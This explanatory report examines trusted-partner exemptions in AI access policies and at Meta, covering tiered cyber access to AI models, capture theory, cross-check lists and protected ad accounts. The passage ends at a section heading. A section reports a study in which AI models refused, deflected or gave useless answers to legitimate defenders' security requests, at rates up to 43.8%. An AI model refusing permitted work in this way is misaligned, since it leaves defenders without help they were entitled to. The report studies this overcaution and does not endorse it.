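# Do trusted-partner exemptions in AI access policies invite capture and unequal enforcement?

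## What trusted-partner exemptions are and why they are granted

A trusted-partner exemption is a standing arrangement in which a rule-maker waives, delays or relaxes a rule for a named party it vouches for. Large online platforms have made such arrangements for more than a decade, mostly with prominent users and big customers. AI companies began using them in earnest in 2026, when their models became so good at finding software flaws that the companies no longer wanted to give everyone the same tool. Defenders argue that rules written for millions of strangers fit known experts badly. Critics say that lists of favoured parties tend to grow, that exemptions let some people do what others are punished for, and that favoured parties may end up shaping the rules.

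An exemption can take three forms: extra review, a waived rule or early access. Extra review keeps the rule in force but adds a check before a violation is penalised, as Meta's cross-check lists do for prominent users. The partner gains time, because a post usually stays up while it waits for a reviewer. A waived rule lets the partner do things that others may not. OpenAI's verified access for security work, for example, lets approved users get answers that the company's models would refuse to give unverified users. Early access changes only when the partner can use a model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software flaws, gave selected organisations a head start, which is valuable until others catch up.

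### Structured and tiered access

The AI exemptions all depend on structured access, which means offering a model through a controlled service instead of releasing the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the reasoning. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove the safety features and pass copies on, and the developer cannot take it back. Keeping the model on the developer's own servers prevents this. It also lets the developer check who users are, monitor their requests, limit the number of requests and switch off a capability that turns out to be dangerous. The paper's early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered only to approved users, allowing some uses, banning others and judging the rest case by case.

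Tiered access is structured access that gives verified users more capability or fewer refusals than the public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, each combining access to the Mythos models with looser safeguards. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations and covers work such as analysing malware. Red Team Access is open only to organisations, with at most 75 people in each, and adds writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for up to 25 people and covers authorised attacks on systems like power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to every tier, so none of them permits mass destruction of data. For the public, CyberScoop reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had built guardrails into its Fable 5 model that would hand sensitive topics such as cybersecurity to older, less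 powerful models.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers, who may have a commercial interest in who gets access and who answer to nobody for the choice. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms instead. He added that open release lets each user use the tool but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it, so it does not distribute power in the way people assume. His reply is fair, but it leaves the developer to decide alone until an outside body sets the terms.

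### Unequal enforcement, drift and auditability

Enforcement is unequal when the same conduct has different consequences depending on who did it. Tiered access is unequal by design. An employee of an approved testing firm is allowed to have Claude, Anthropic's model, write an exploit, but an equally skilled independent researcher is not, because Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the two users pose different risks. They may, because firms in the higher tier have to attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, safeguards that a lone researcher can hardly match.

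An exemption drifts when its membership, scope or duration grows beyond its stated purpose without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a chemist wins free access to a model for one project, the programme sets no end date, and two years later her students are using the account for something else. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI and found that six stated no duration. A similar case appears in the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Applicants for the top tier face an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government, but organisations already in the restricted release of Mythos moved into that tier without fresh approval for current models. Membership of one list became membership of another, though this is not quite drift because Anthropic decided on the move and announced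 it.

Auditability is whether someone outside the deciding team can check who is exempt, why, and with what results. Nine of Lavinda's ten programmes published at least one eligibility condition, but seven reported no measure of use or outcome, so outsiders mostly could not learn the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for much stricter scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable models. Outside auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information, test a company's practices against a standard, and verify its claims about safety and security.

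### Capture, and what would count as evidence of it

Capture occurs when a rule-maker's decisions come to serve the parties its rules should constrain. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. Political scientists in the 1950s were already describing agencies that bent to the industries they oversaw, and in 1971 the economist George Stigler developed a theory to explain this. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, describe it as a kind of market. The state can compel people and firms cannot, so firms want the state to use that power to subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hinder rival products or hold prices up. Politicians provide these favours in return for money and support. A few firms with a great deal at stake will out-organise a public in which each person loses a little and has almost no reason to follow the matter.

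One of the barriers Carrigan and Coglianese mention is the grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a new requirement. Whatever the legislators' reason for writing it, the clause raises newcomers' costs relative to those of the exempt firms.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his theory. He found that American states with shorter railway hauls set stricter limits on trucks, which compete with trains on short routes, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese note that longer hauls may simply reflect sparse populations, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people in sparsely populated states. Legislators who cared only about safety might therefore have set the same limits.

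Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, responded to a long run of such overreaching with a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture has to:

- offer an account of the public interest that an opponent could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry wanted the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

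Under this test, a benefit to an industry does not by itself prove capture. Nearly every rule benefits somebody, and an industry can gain by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also suits the industry.

Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 to warn against weak evidence of capture. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would lean towards the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it is only a prediction by a man with a stake in the matter, not evidence of what the commission did. The case they consider closest to meeting their standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the now defunct agency that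 controlled entry into US air transport. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulators like the board had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they oversaw. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the airlines themselves helped bring this about.

Other writers define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention "in any of its forms", which is broad enough to include most lobbying. The article also argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to look for capture, but they do not establish that it has happened.

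An access list differs from the classic setting because the rule-maker is often a company and the exempt party its customer. The stricter test still works if the rule's stated purpose takes the place of the public interest. If a company waives a safety check for its largest customer simply because it values the revenue, that is favouritism and may well be wrong, but it is not capture, because the customer did nothing to bend the rule. It becomes capture when the customer presses for the waiver, the company's decisions shift in response, and the check no longer serves its purpose. Showing this would require the criteria from before and after the change, the correspondence in between, and records of how similar applicants without leverage were treated.

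Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture by degree. They call it weak when the distorted rule still leaves the public better off than no rule would, and strong when it does not. They suspect that most capture is weak, in which case the remedy is to repair the rule rather than abolish it.

### The case for exemptions

In cybersecurity, the main argument for exemptions is called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines it as shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The argument assumes that determined attackers will get comparable tools anyway, by stealing a model, using openly available ones slightly behind the best, or building their own. If a developer withholds a model from everyone, defenders are therefore exposed to attackers who already have something similar, a condition the report calls an "offensive overhang".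 Releasing the model to everyone gives attackers and defenders access at the same time. Giving it first to the people who maintain widely used software lets them fix flaws before attackers can find them.

Trusted-partner exemptions give defenders time, though perhaps not much. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, cite estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months. They add that access is only a starting point, since hospitals and utilities often cannot fix flaws as fast as the models find them.

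*Asymmetry by Design* proposes tightening access as capability rises, from actively promoting weaker tools to denying access by default to the most dangerous. Its sample scheme puts makers of operating systems and security products in the top tier, with minimal safeguards, because they can use the tool well and guard it against theft, and their fixes protect everyone who runs their software. Smaller vendors and independent researchers are in the next tier, with partial access. *Asymmetry by Design* admits that such tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and that schools, water utilities and healthcare facilities are already frequent targets with little money for protection.

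That admission makes capture harder to detect. A list drawn up honestly, by skill and reach, would contain many of the same large companies as a list meant to please important customers, so outsiders who see only the names cannot tell which it is. In an essay for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees make the related complaint that when access decisions are opaque, those excluded can only guess whether the cause was "risk, relevance, or relationships", and the developer becomes a gatekeeper to other companies' markets. Comcast has an obvious interest in getting onto such lists, but that does not weaken the argument.

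The other argument is that refusing legitimate experts does harm. A dual-use request is one whose answer helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in repairing a program or in breaking into it. A model that refuses such requests will sometimes treat a legitimate one as a violation, which is called a false positive.

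*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models fail to help defenders, using requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All 2,390 requests came from legitimate users, yet the models refused, deflected or gave uselessly generic answers to 12.2% of them. The rate reached 43.8% for hardening a system against attack and 34.3% for analysing malware. It was zero for reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks.

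When students told the model they had permission, 21.8% of their requests failed, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claim and sent the same tasks again, the failure rate fell to 13.7%. The three models dated from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to refusals today. The problem with stated permission is likely to last longer, because anyone, including an attacker, can claim to have it, so there is good reason for a model to discount the claim. A check made outside the conversation can provide the missing evidence. OpenAI added further tiers to its verified access for security work in April 2026, after some partners had dual-use requests refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

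Better filters would weaken this argument for exemptions. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a request by its technical substance instead of its topic or the user's stated intent. It weighs what the answer would contribute to an attack, and how risky and complex that attack would be, against the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such things. Many experts might not need an exemption from a filter built this way. Some would still need one, because some answers help attackers and defenders equally and the text of the request does not show which of them is asking.

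### A worked example

A filter's usefulness depends heavily on how many of the requests it screens are legitimate. Suppose a hypothetical filter stops 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate ones. If a share *p* of the traffic is malicious, the filter wrongly blocks 0.1(1 − *p*) / (0.9*p*) legitimate requests for every malicious one it stops. The same filter can therefore work well for one group of users and block too many legitimate requests from another.

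| Traffic | Requests | Malicious | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Wrongful blocks per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, 1% malicious | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,000 | 11 |
| Verified users, 0.01% malicious | 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 9,999 | about 1,100 |
| Verified users, with 1% of traffic from resold accounts | 100,000 | about 510 | about 459 | about 9,949 | about 22 |

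Suppose someone judges that one malicious request does as much harm as 100 wrongful refusals. The filter is then worth keeping for the public, because it wrongly refuses 11 requests for each malicious one it blocks. For verified users it wrongly refuses about 1,100 for each malicious one, so exempting them is clearly justified.

If some verified users resell their accounts, so that 1% of the verified traffic comes from strangers and half of that is malicious, the resold accounts add 500 malicious requests to the original 10 or so. The filter would then refuse only about 22 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. By the same judgment as before, it should be turned back on, even though the other 99% of the traffic is as honest as it was. The case for the exemption therefore depends on keeping even a small number of untrusted users out of verified accounts.

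The example assumes that the filter is equally accurate in both groups and that all malicious requests do equal harm. Neither assumption is likely to hold. Security professionals ask more questions that look like attacks, so the filter would probably block them more often than it blocks the public, which favours the exemption. But a malicious request from someone on the list may reach a stronger model and do more harm, which counts against the exemption.

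The people who design these schemes worry about leaks. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warn that restricting a model to selected defenders creates a high-value target whose safety depends on every partner's security. Anthropic can remove partners from its programme for serving customers without approval, and it is phasing out long-lived access keys, which are easy to steal or share. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would tie all use of the most capable systems to identity checks, logging and revocation, so that each use can be traced to an accountable party.

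### Five questions for any exemption

Arrangements as different as a social network's list of celebrities and a government's list of approved companies can be compared by asking the same questions about each.

- **Who gets on the list?** Published criteria let an outsider compare the members with the stated purpose. Without them, a list chosen on merit and a list chosen for revenue look alike.
- **Who decides?** A sales team, a safety team and a public official have different reasons to say yes, and capture works through whoever holds the decision.
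- **What does the exemption waive?** A delay before a penalty, a permission that others lack and a few weeks' head start carry different risks.
- **What does the grantor measure?** Wrongful refusals are the usual reason for granting an exemption, and misuse by exempt parties is its main cost. A grantor that counts neither cannot know whether the bargain holds. The Comcast authors' own five questions for an access regime cover eligibility, participants' duties, sequencing, coordination and rules, but none of them asks what the access achieved.
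- **How does the status end?** It may lapse on a date, end after a violation or simply continue. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

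## Meta's cross-check lists for prominent users

Cross-check is Meta's system for giving some posts on Facebook and Instagram extra human review before the company removes them. Meta started it in 2013 and for years ran it entirely from lists of accounts. The lists included politicians, celebrities, publishers, large advertisers and some human rights defenders. By October 2021 they held about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Most of what outsiders know about how the system worked comes from the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022. Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions, and the Board's recommendations do not bind the company.

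### How the programme came to light

The Board learned of cross-check in 2021, while reviewing Meta's suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Meta left the system out of the material it sent and described it only after the Board asked whether the account had received different treatment. In its decision that May, the Board told Meta to explain how cross-check worked and to report how often its decisions were wrong, compared with ordinary enforcement.

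Four months later the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to the Oversight Board, the Journal described a programme that exempted Meta's most influential users from normal moderation. Some employees had called its "whitelisting" practices "not publicly defensible". Listed users also had 24 hours to edit or delete an offending post and avoid any penalty. The Independent reported that Haugen accused Meta of repeatedly lying to the Board about the programme. After Meta briefed it, the Board reached the milder finding that the team responsible had "not been fully forthcoming", and had sometimes left out relevant information or given only part of it.

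A week after that briefing, Clegg (2021) announced in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* that the company would ask the Board for advice on whom to prioritise and how to manage the programme. Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, presented the request as proactive, though it came eight years into the programme and two weeks after the leak.

### A flagged post from a listed account

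Suppose a singer on one of the lists posts something that Meta's software identifies as hate speech. If an ordinary user had posted it, Meta would usually remove it at once. The singer's post stays up, and people can go on liking and sharing it, while it passes through as many as five reviews:

1. Software or a moderator flags the post as breaking a rule.
2. A regional "Market Team", whose members know the language and the country, looks at it. If they find no violation, the process ends. If they do find one, they cannot remove the post and have to pass it on.
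3. The Early Response Team, which knows the policies in more depth, looks again. It is the first group that can authorise removal.
4. In difficult or risky cases, that team consults subject experts and staff from the public policy, communications and legal departments.
5. On rare occasions the company's global leadership decides.

The post comes down only if every reviewer who sees it finds a violation, so a single reviewer can keep it up at any stage. Suppose every reviewer is wrong one time in ten, in either direction, and that their errors are independent. An innocent post that the software has flagged comes down only if the Market Team and the Early Response Team are both wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A post that breaks the rules stays up if either team is wrong, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. If it goes through all four later reviews, its chance of staying up rises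 to 34%.

Real errors would overlap more than this. The Early Response Team had no regional or language expertise and relied on the Market Team's translations and notes, so a misreading at the second stage could easily carry over into the third. With only those two reviews, overlap would move both figures towards 10%. In any case, Meta deliberately tilted the system towards leaving content up. It told the Oversight Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of violating content, "due to the perception of censorship".

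During the extra review, the Early Response Team could also apply policies that depend on context, and it could leave up a post that broke a rule if the post was newsworthy or did not violate the rule's purpose. Only about one in 10,000 flagged posts reached reviewers with these powers, while posts from listed accounts were certain to reach them before Meta took any action. Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone. The Board called this misleading because so few posts reached someone who could apply all of them.

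Cross-check also delayed decisions. Meta's target for the Market Team's review was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. A final decision took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest wait in the queue was 222 days. Meta said it had classed the posts that waited longest as low in severity. But it told the Board that most views come while a post is fresh, so a decision after five days usually comes after most of the audience has seen the post.

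Meta could move faster when it wanted to. If a government asked it to remove content, a specialised team could act immediately, whether or not the account was on a cross-check list.

### An ordinary user's post

In 2021 Meta added a second route into cross-check, called General Secondary Review, which by early 2022 could take a post from any user. The Board understood this change to be partly a response to the criticism that followed Haugen's disclosures.

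A teacher with 200 followers might post a photograph of her mastectomy scar, which Meta's rules allow but its software flags as nudity. A program called the cross-check ranker then scores the post on how sensitive or topical the subject is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be mistaken, how many people will probably see the post, and how sensitive the account is. Meta removes the photograph immediately if the score is low, but if the score is high, it leaves the post up and queues it for review by a Market Team or an outside contractor.

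The Market Teams had to review posts from listed accounts first, and they often ran out of time. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, it "timed out" and Meta applied the original penalty without further review. So when reviewers were overstretched, the teacher's post came down while the singer's stayed up. Even if someone did review the teacher's photograph, it would probably never reach the Early Response Team, which could make exceptions.

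Meta's figures on mistakes make it hard to defend reviewing listed accounts first and giving the content-based queue only the leftover reviewer time. Meta judged cross-check by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers later found to break no rule. A high rate means the system is catching real mistakes. The rate for the content-based queue was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% that spring. For listed accounts, it ranged from 30% to 90% over a year. At 90%, every 100 reviews prevent the wrongful removal of 90 posts but leave 10 violating posts up for days. At 30%, the numbers are 30 and 70. By Meta's own measure, the queue was the more dependable use of reviewers' time.

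The Oversight Board concluded that Meta was very probably removing many legitimate posts when they timed out before review. This inference is reasonable, although the exact share is uncertain. The ranker was supposed to put the most likely mistakes first, so the unreviewed posts may have included more real violations than the reviewed ones. The ranker also took fame into account, since account sensitivity was one of its two most heavily weighted factors and Meta derived it largely from the same lists.

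### Technical corrections and how they combined

Separately from cross-check, Meta exempted particular accounts from enforcement for particular kinds of violation. It called these exemptions "technical corrections", while press reports called them whitelisting. Meta's systems first checked whether a correction applied to a flagged post, and if one did, they did not penalize the post for that violation. Meta was applying about a thousand corrections a day when it briefed the Board. It did not disclose how many accounts benefited or what kinds of accounts they were.

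Some of these exemptions made sense. Meta gives the example of reputable publishers that its spam filter wrongly flags because they post so often. Sending each flagged post to a human would waste reviewers' time, and blocking the posts would benefit no one.

Corrections caused trouble when they combined, because different teams could each grant one to the same account without knowing about the others. For example, the spam team might exempt a celebrity magazine because it posts forty times a day. The team that looks for fake accounts might exempt it because it runs fan pages in actors' names. A third team, tired of complaints about swimwear photographs, might exempt it from the nudity rules. Each decision is narrow and has a reason, but together they free the magazine from most of the penalties it was likely to face, a result nobody proposed or would have approved.

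Meta admitted to the Oversight Board that something like this had happened. It blamed a "lack of governance", which had "inadvertently resulted in some entities not receiving many enforcement actions". This is a clear case of drift, because Meta itself says it did not intend the exemptions to be so broad. Reviewing exemptions one at a time would not have caught the problem, because someone had to add up all the exemptions that applied to each account.

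Meta has since tightened the system. It told the Oversight Board that only four technical corrections were active in September 2022, and it dates the present system to early that year, presumably meaning the version with proper governance. The Board later reported that Meta had cut the list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. But in its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said that unauthorised or unnecessary cross-check tags, the labels that put an account on a list, could accidentally block enforcement, so it had restricted who could create new ones. It had no fully automated way to find such blocks, and it downgraded its firm commitment to search for them regularly to an assessment of whether it could.

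| | Listed accounts | Content-based queue | Technical corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can benefit | Accounts that Meta has put on a list | Any user whose post the ranker scores highly | Accounts that Meta has exempted from a particular rule |
| What happens to a flagged post | It stays up during review | It stays up during review | It stays up, with no review |
| If reviewers run out of time | It stays up until someone decides | Meta applies the original penalty after two to four days | Does not arise |
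| Share of reviewed posts that broke no rule | 30% to 90% | 70% to 80% | No reviews to count |

### Who got onto the lists

The length of Meta's cross-check list is not surprising given how easily employees could add accounts. Until September 2020, most employees could add one themselves. After that, any employee could request an addition, but only a designated group could make it. Even in 2022, one member of that group could add an account without a second person's review.

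By 2022 Meta had sorted the listed accounts into six categories: government and civic figures; people involved in major world events; media organisations, businesses and creators, including advertisers; accounts that Meta had wrongly penalised in the past; accounts that posed a legal risk; and accounts whose content was already under review. One criterion for businesses and creators was how much money the account spent or brought in across Meta's apps. Meta says it listed high-value advertisers partly "to protect revenue".

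Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. It tagged an account "extremely high severity" if a mistake would involve the chief executive or the chief operating officer. The Oversight Board took this to mean that a key purpose of the lists was to avoid provoking people who could go directly to senior executives or stir up a public controversy.

Listing a company for its high spending is only favouritism. Sparing people because they can reach an executive comes closer to capture, since their ability to pressure Meta has become a reason to enforce the rules on them more gently. But the criteria show only that Meta expected pressure and acted to avoid it. The Board did not document any account holder who pressed for a place on the list and got one, and Carpenter and Moss's test would require something of that kind.

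People with less leverage had a harder time getting onto the lists. Meta had a dedicated team to ensure that the lists included every eligible government official and organisation. It had no comparable system for identifying the journalists and human rights defenders in each country who needed protection, and left that to scattered decisions by staff who knew the region. The Board feared that the people most at risk of wrongful removal were the least likely to be added, because finding them around the world takes effort and money.

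The lists also overrepresented the United States and Canada. The two countries had about 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but they accounted for 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts that went through list-based review. Some of this may reflect where globally famous people and companies are based. The Board also pointed to revenue, since Meta's average revenue per person in the two countries was about three times the European figure and 12 times the Asia-Pacific figure.

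Getting off the lists was less straightforward. Tags generally expired after a year, when Meta was supposed to reassess the account, but tags for government and civic figures had no default expiry date. Meta did not indicate to the Board that an account's record of breaking the rules affected whether it stayed listed. In its later reply, Meta said that repeated violations could bring forward an account's next audit but would not be enough by themselves to remove it from the lists. It argued that it could still wrongly remove a past offender's content, and that the mistake might still be severe for the community or for Meta's business interests. This argument is logical, but it also means that a listed account could keep breaking the rules and benefiting from delayed enforcement, at least until Meta penalized it under the ordinary strike system.

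### The Neymar case

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate imagery of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent. According to the Guardian, the video was online for more than a day, and an internal review found that people had viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it.

Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews, which the Oversight Board found hard to accept. The violation was grave and the account had more than 100 million followers, so any working system of priorities should have put the post first. Meta said in 2023 that it already removed some extremely severe content before cross-check review was finished. If that safeguard existed when Neymar posted, it did not prevent the delay.

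The penalty is stronger evidence of unequal enforcement than the delay. Meta normally disables the account for this violation, but when the Board asked about this case, Meta eventually disclosed that it had only removed the content. A backlog can explain a late decision, but not a lighter penalty than an ordinary user would have received.

The Board also noted that Meta later announced a commercial deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook Gaming and share videos with his more than 166 million Instagram followers. The Board cited no evidence that the deal was under discussion when Meta chose the penalty, or that whoever chose it had commercial reasons. The case does establish unequal enforcement on a serious matter. How often this happened is unknown. This example became public only because of a whistleblower, and Meta told the Board that it had no statistically significant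 data comparing the penalties for cross-checked accounts with those for everyone else.

### What the Board could and could not check

The public could find out very little about cross-check. Meta did not tell users that they were on a list, or tell people who reported a listed account's post that a different procedure would apply. It also did not publish how it compiled or audited the lists.

The Board had far better access but still struggled to get information from Meta. It asked Meta 74 questions, of which Meta answered 58 fully, 11 partly and five not at all. Some answers took months. The Board repeatedly asked to see the list, but Meta refused, saying that disclosure would breach its legal obligations on user privacy. The Board took legal advice and replied that this problem could be overcome.

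Almost five months after the first request, Meta supplied a list with the names removed. It gave each account's type, the country and language the user had chosen, and whether Meta considered the account "civic" or a "partner". These labels were too broad to be much use, since "civic" covered both heads of government and what Meta calls civic influencers, and "partner" covered both news organisations and celebrities. A quarter of the Instagram accounts had no country, language or either label, so the Board learned only that they existed. It could not tell whether journalists or dissidents in a particular country had the same protection as the officials they criticised.

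An equally serious problem was that Meta did not show the Board any data on whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. The overturn rate does not measure accuracy. It records how often a later reviewer disagreed with the first, and it would rise if reviewers became either better at spotting mistakes or more reluctant to upset important people. To tell which had happened, someone with no stake in the relationship would have to judge a sample of the finished decisions again. The Board pointed out that accuracy data of this kind would be a key sign of whether considerations other than the content rules were influencing the results.

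In May and June 2022, about 35% of the content in cross-check also could not be appealed to the Oversight Board. As a result, posts from the accounts with the largest audiences were among those least certain to reach this outside reviewer.

### Meta's defence

Meta justifies cross-check by the size of its platforms. In the period the Board examined, the company was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even if it got 99% of them right, it would make a million mistakes a day. Some of these affected people the rules should protect. Meta mentioned journalists who report on banned armed groups from conflict zones, and people who repost hate speech aimed at them to condemn it. No company could give every flagged post several careful reviews, so it makes sense to reserve them for posts where a mistake would do the most damage.

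Clegg added that getting decisions right is especially important on highly visible pages because so many people see them. That is true, and it applies equally to posts that break the rules. Cross-check protected the audience of a page with 100 million followers from losing legitimate posts to wrongful removal, but not from seeing harmful posts whose removal was wrongly delayed.

The Oversight Board accepted much of the defence. It agreed that Meta needed to catch wrongful removals as well as missed violations, and that a system for preventing mistakes could help protect important content. In its own cases, it had seen Meta wrongly remove an Indigenous artist's work against hatred, a news outlet's report that mentioned the Taliban, and a post about breast cancer symptoms. It was even willing to let Meta keep advertisers and other business partners on a list, provided that frequent rule-breakers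 were removed and that reviewing the partners' content didn't take reviewers away from cases involving human rights.

The Board did not accept Meta's description of cross-check. Meta talked about journalists and community leaders when it explained the programme, but it had clearer criteria for big spenders and government officials than for either group. Meta had also chosen how many reviewers to hire, and with more of them, the queue for ordinary users would have timed out less often. The Board concluded that cross-check appeared "more directly structured and calibrated to satisfy business concerns". It said that a business may pursue such concerns but should not present the result as a way of protecting human rights.

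Meta needed some form of second review because of the scale of its platforms, but that scale does not justify guaranteeing one based on who was posting, when the content-based queue was catching mistakes at a steadier rate.

### The programme since 2022

Meta had already made substantial changes by the time the Board reported. Clegg listed annual reviews of the lists, written criteria for adding accounts, and a process for removing them to keep the list from growing unchecked. In March 2023 the company accepted most of the Board's 32 recommendations at least in part. The Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlog of posts from listed accounts. In April 2024 Meta renamed the list-based part of the programme from Early Response Secondary Review to Sensitive Entity Secondary Review.

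Meta also scaled back a notification process that often delayed enforcement against listed accounts. By the end of 2024, it had ended the process for media organisations, businesses and creators, and was planning to end it for most government and civic accounts. It intended to keep the process for the most sensitive of these accounts, such as those of national leaders.

Towards the end of 2024, Meta began a "significant expansion" of cross-check to protect more users, businesses and organisations from wrongful penalties. To staff the expansion, it moved its regional specialists to the final layer of review, which left them without the capacity to look regularly for accounts that deserved a place on the lists. Meta could also no longer guarantee that reviewers at the layer below could take context into account. It dropped its commitment to separate the accounts it listed for business reasons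 from those it listed on human rights grounds, and postponed publishing fuller definitions of who was eligible. The expansion had a reasonable purpose, but it set back several changes that would have let outsiders see whom the programme served.

In March 2025 the cross-check teams went back to the Oversight Board to ask how they could cover more people. According to *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), Meta responded by investing more in a separate system called Dynamic Multi-Review, while its most specialised reviewers kept the most sensitive material, such as activism and journalism. Meta describes this in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* as part of carrying out the Board's opinion.

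Dynamic Multi-Review sends a case to several reviewers and follows the majority decision. The number of reviewers depends on factors such as how widely the post is spreading and how much harm it might do, so a post does not need a famous author to qualify. Unlike the list-based process, majority voting does not favor leaving posts up. If three reviewers are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority would wrongly remove 2.8% of innocent flagged posts and leave up 2.8% of those that broke the rules. On the same assumptions, two list-based reviews in a row would wrongly remove 1% of innocent flagged posts but leave up 19% of those that broke the rules.

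Meta kept the lists, however. In March 2026, Turner (2026) praised the Board in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* as an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". The report's appendix shows how much of the work on cross-check was unfinished. Meta had set up a formal process for regional teams to nominate accounts ahead of important local events, and those teams could already flag persistent offenders for removal from the lists. It was still developing a measure of how long violating posts spend at each stage of review. It could now track wrongful removals across the programme, but it was checking the figures and had not decided how to publish them. The Board had first asked in May 2021 for cross-check's error rates and a comparison with ordinary enforcement.

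## Meta's protected advertising accounts

Meta has given some advertising customers a protection much like cross-check's review queue. If its software flags an ad bought through one of 11 large Chinese agencies, the ad keeps running, and earning Meta money, until a person reviews it. Reuters revealed this in four Pulitzer Prize-winning stories in November and December 2025, drawing on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. In the documents, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion.

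### How many strikes an advertiser could collect

Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and Meta bans an advertiser automatically only if the estimate reaches 95%. If the software rates 100 advertisers as 90% likely to be fraudsters and its estimates are accurate, about 90 of them are fraudsters, and all 100 can go on advertising.

In 2024 Meta began charging such suspects more to win its ad auctions. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that these "penalty bids" were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* (Uren, 2025) calls the surcharge a "two-sided incentive", because Meta keeps the scammer's penalty as profit. The fall in revenue suggests that Meta did not gain overall, but it still earns more from each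 scam ad that runs.

Meta allowed some advertisers more strikes than others, depending on their size. According to a 2024 document, it blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for promoting financial fraud. According to other documents, some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Reuters did not say whether all of those strikes were for fraud, and printed no reply from Meta on this point.

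Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. Suppose the software wrongly flags one ad in 1,000. An honest shop that runs 50 ads a month would take about 13 years to collect eight flags, while an honest agency that runs 30,000 a month would reach eight in about eight days. A single limit for everyone would therefore shut down large honest advertisers. This justifies counting strikes as a share of ads, but not raising the limit for whoever spends most. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, proposed something similar in an interview for *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025). He would measure how often each partner's ads break the rules and drop the partners with the worst rates.

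Meta sometimes kept advertisers even when a very high share of their ads broke its rules. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, violated its rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties but did not say when. Reporters who looked for the company's listed headquarters found that the address did not exist.

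### The limit on lost revenue

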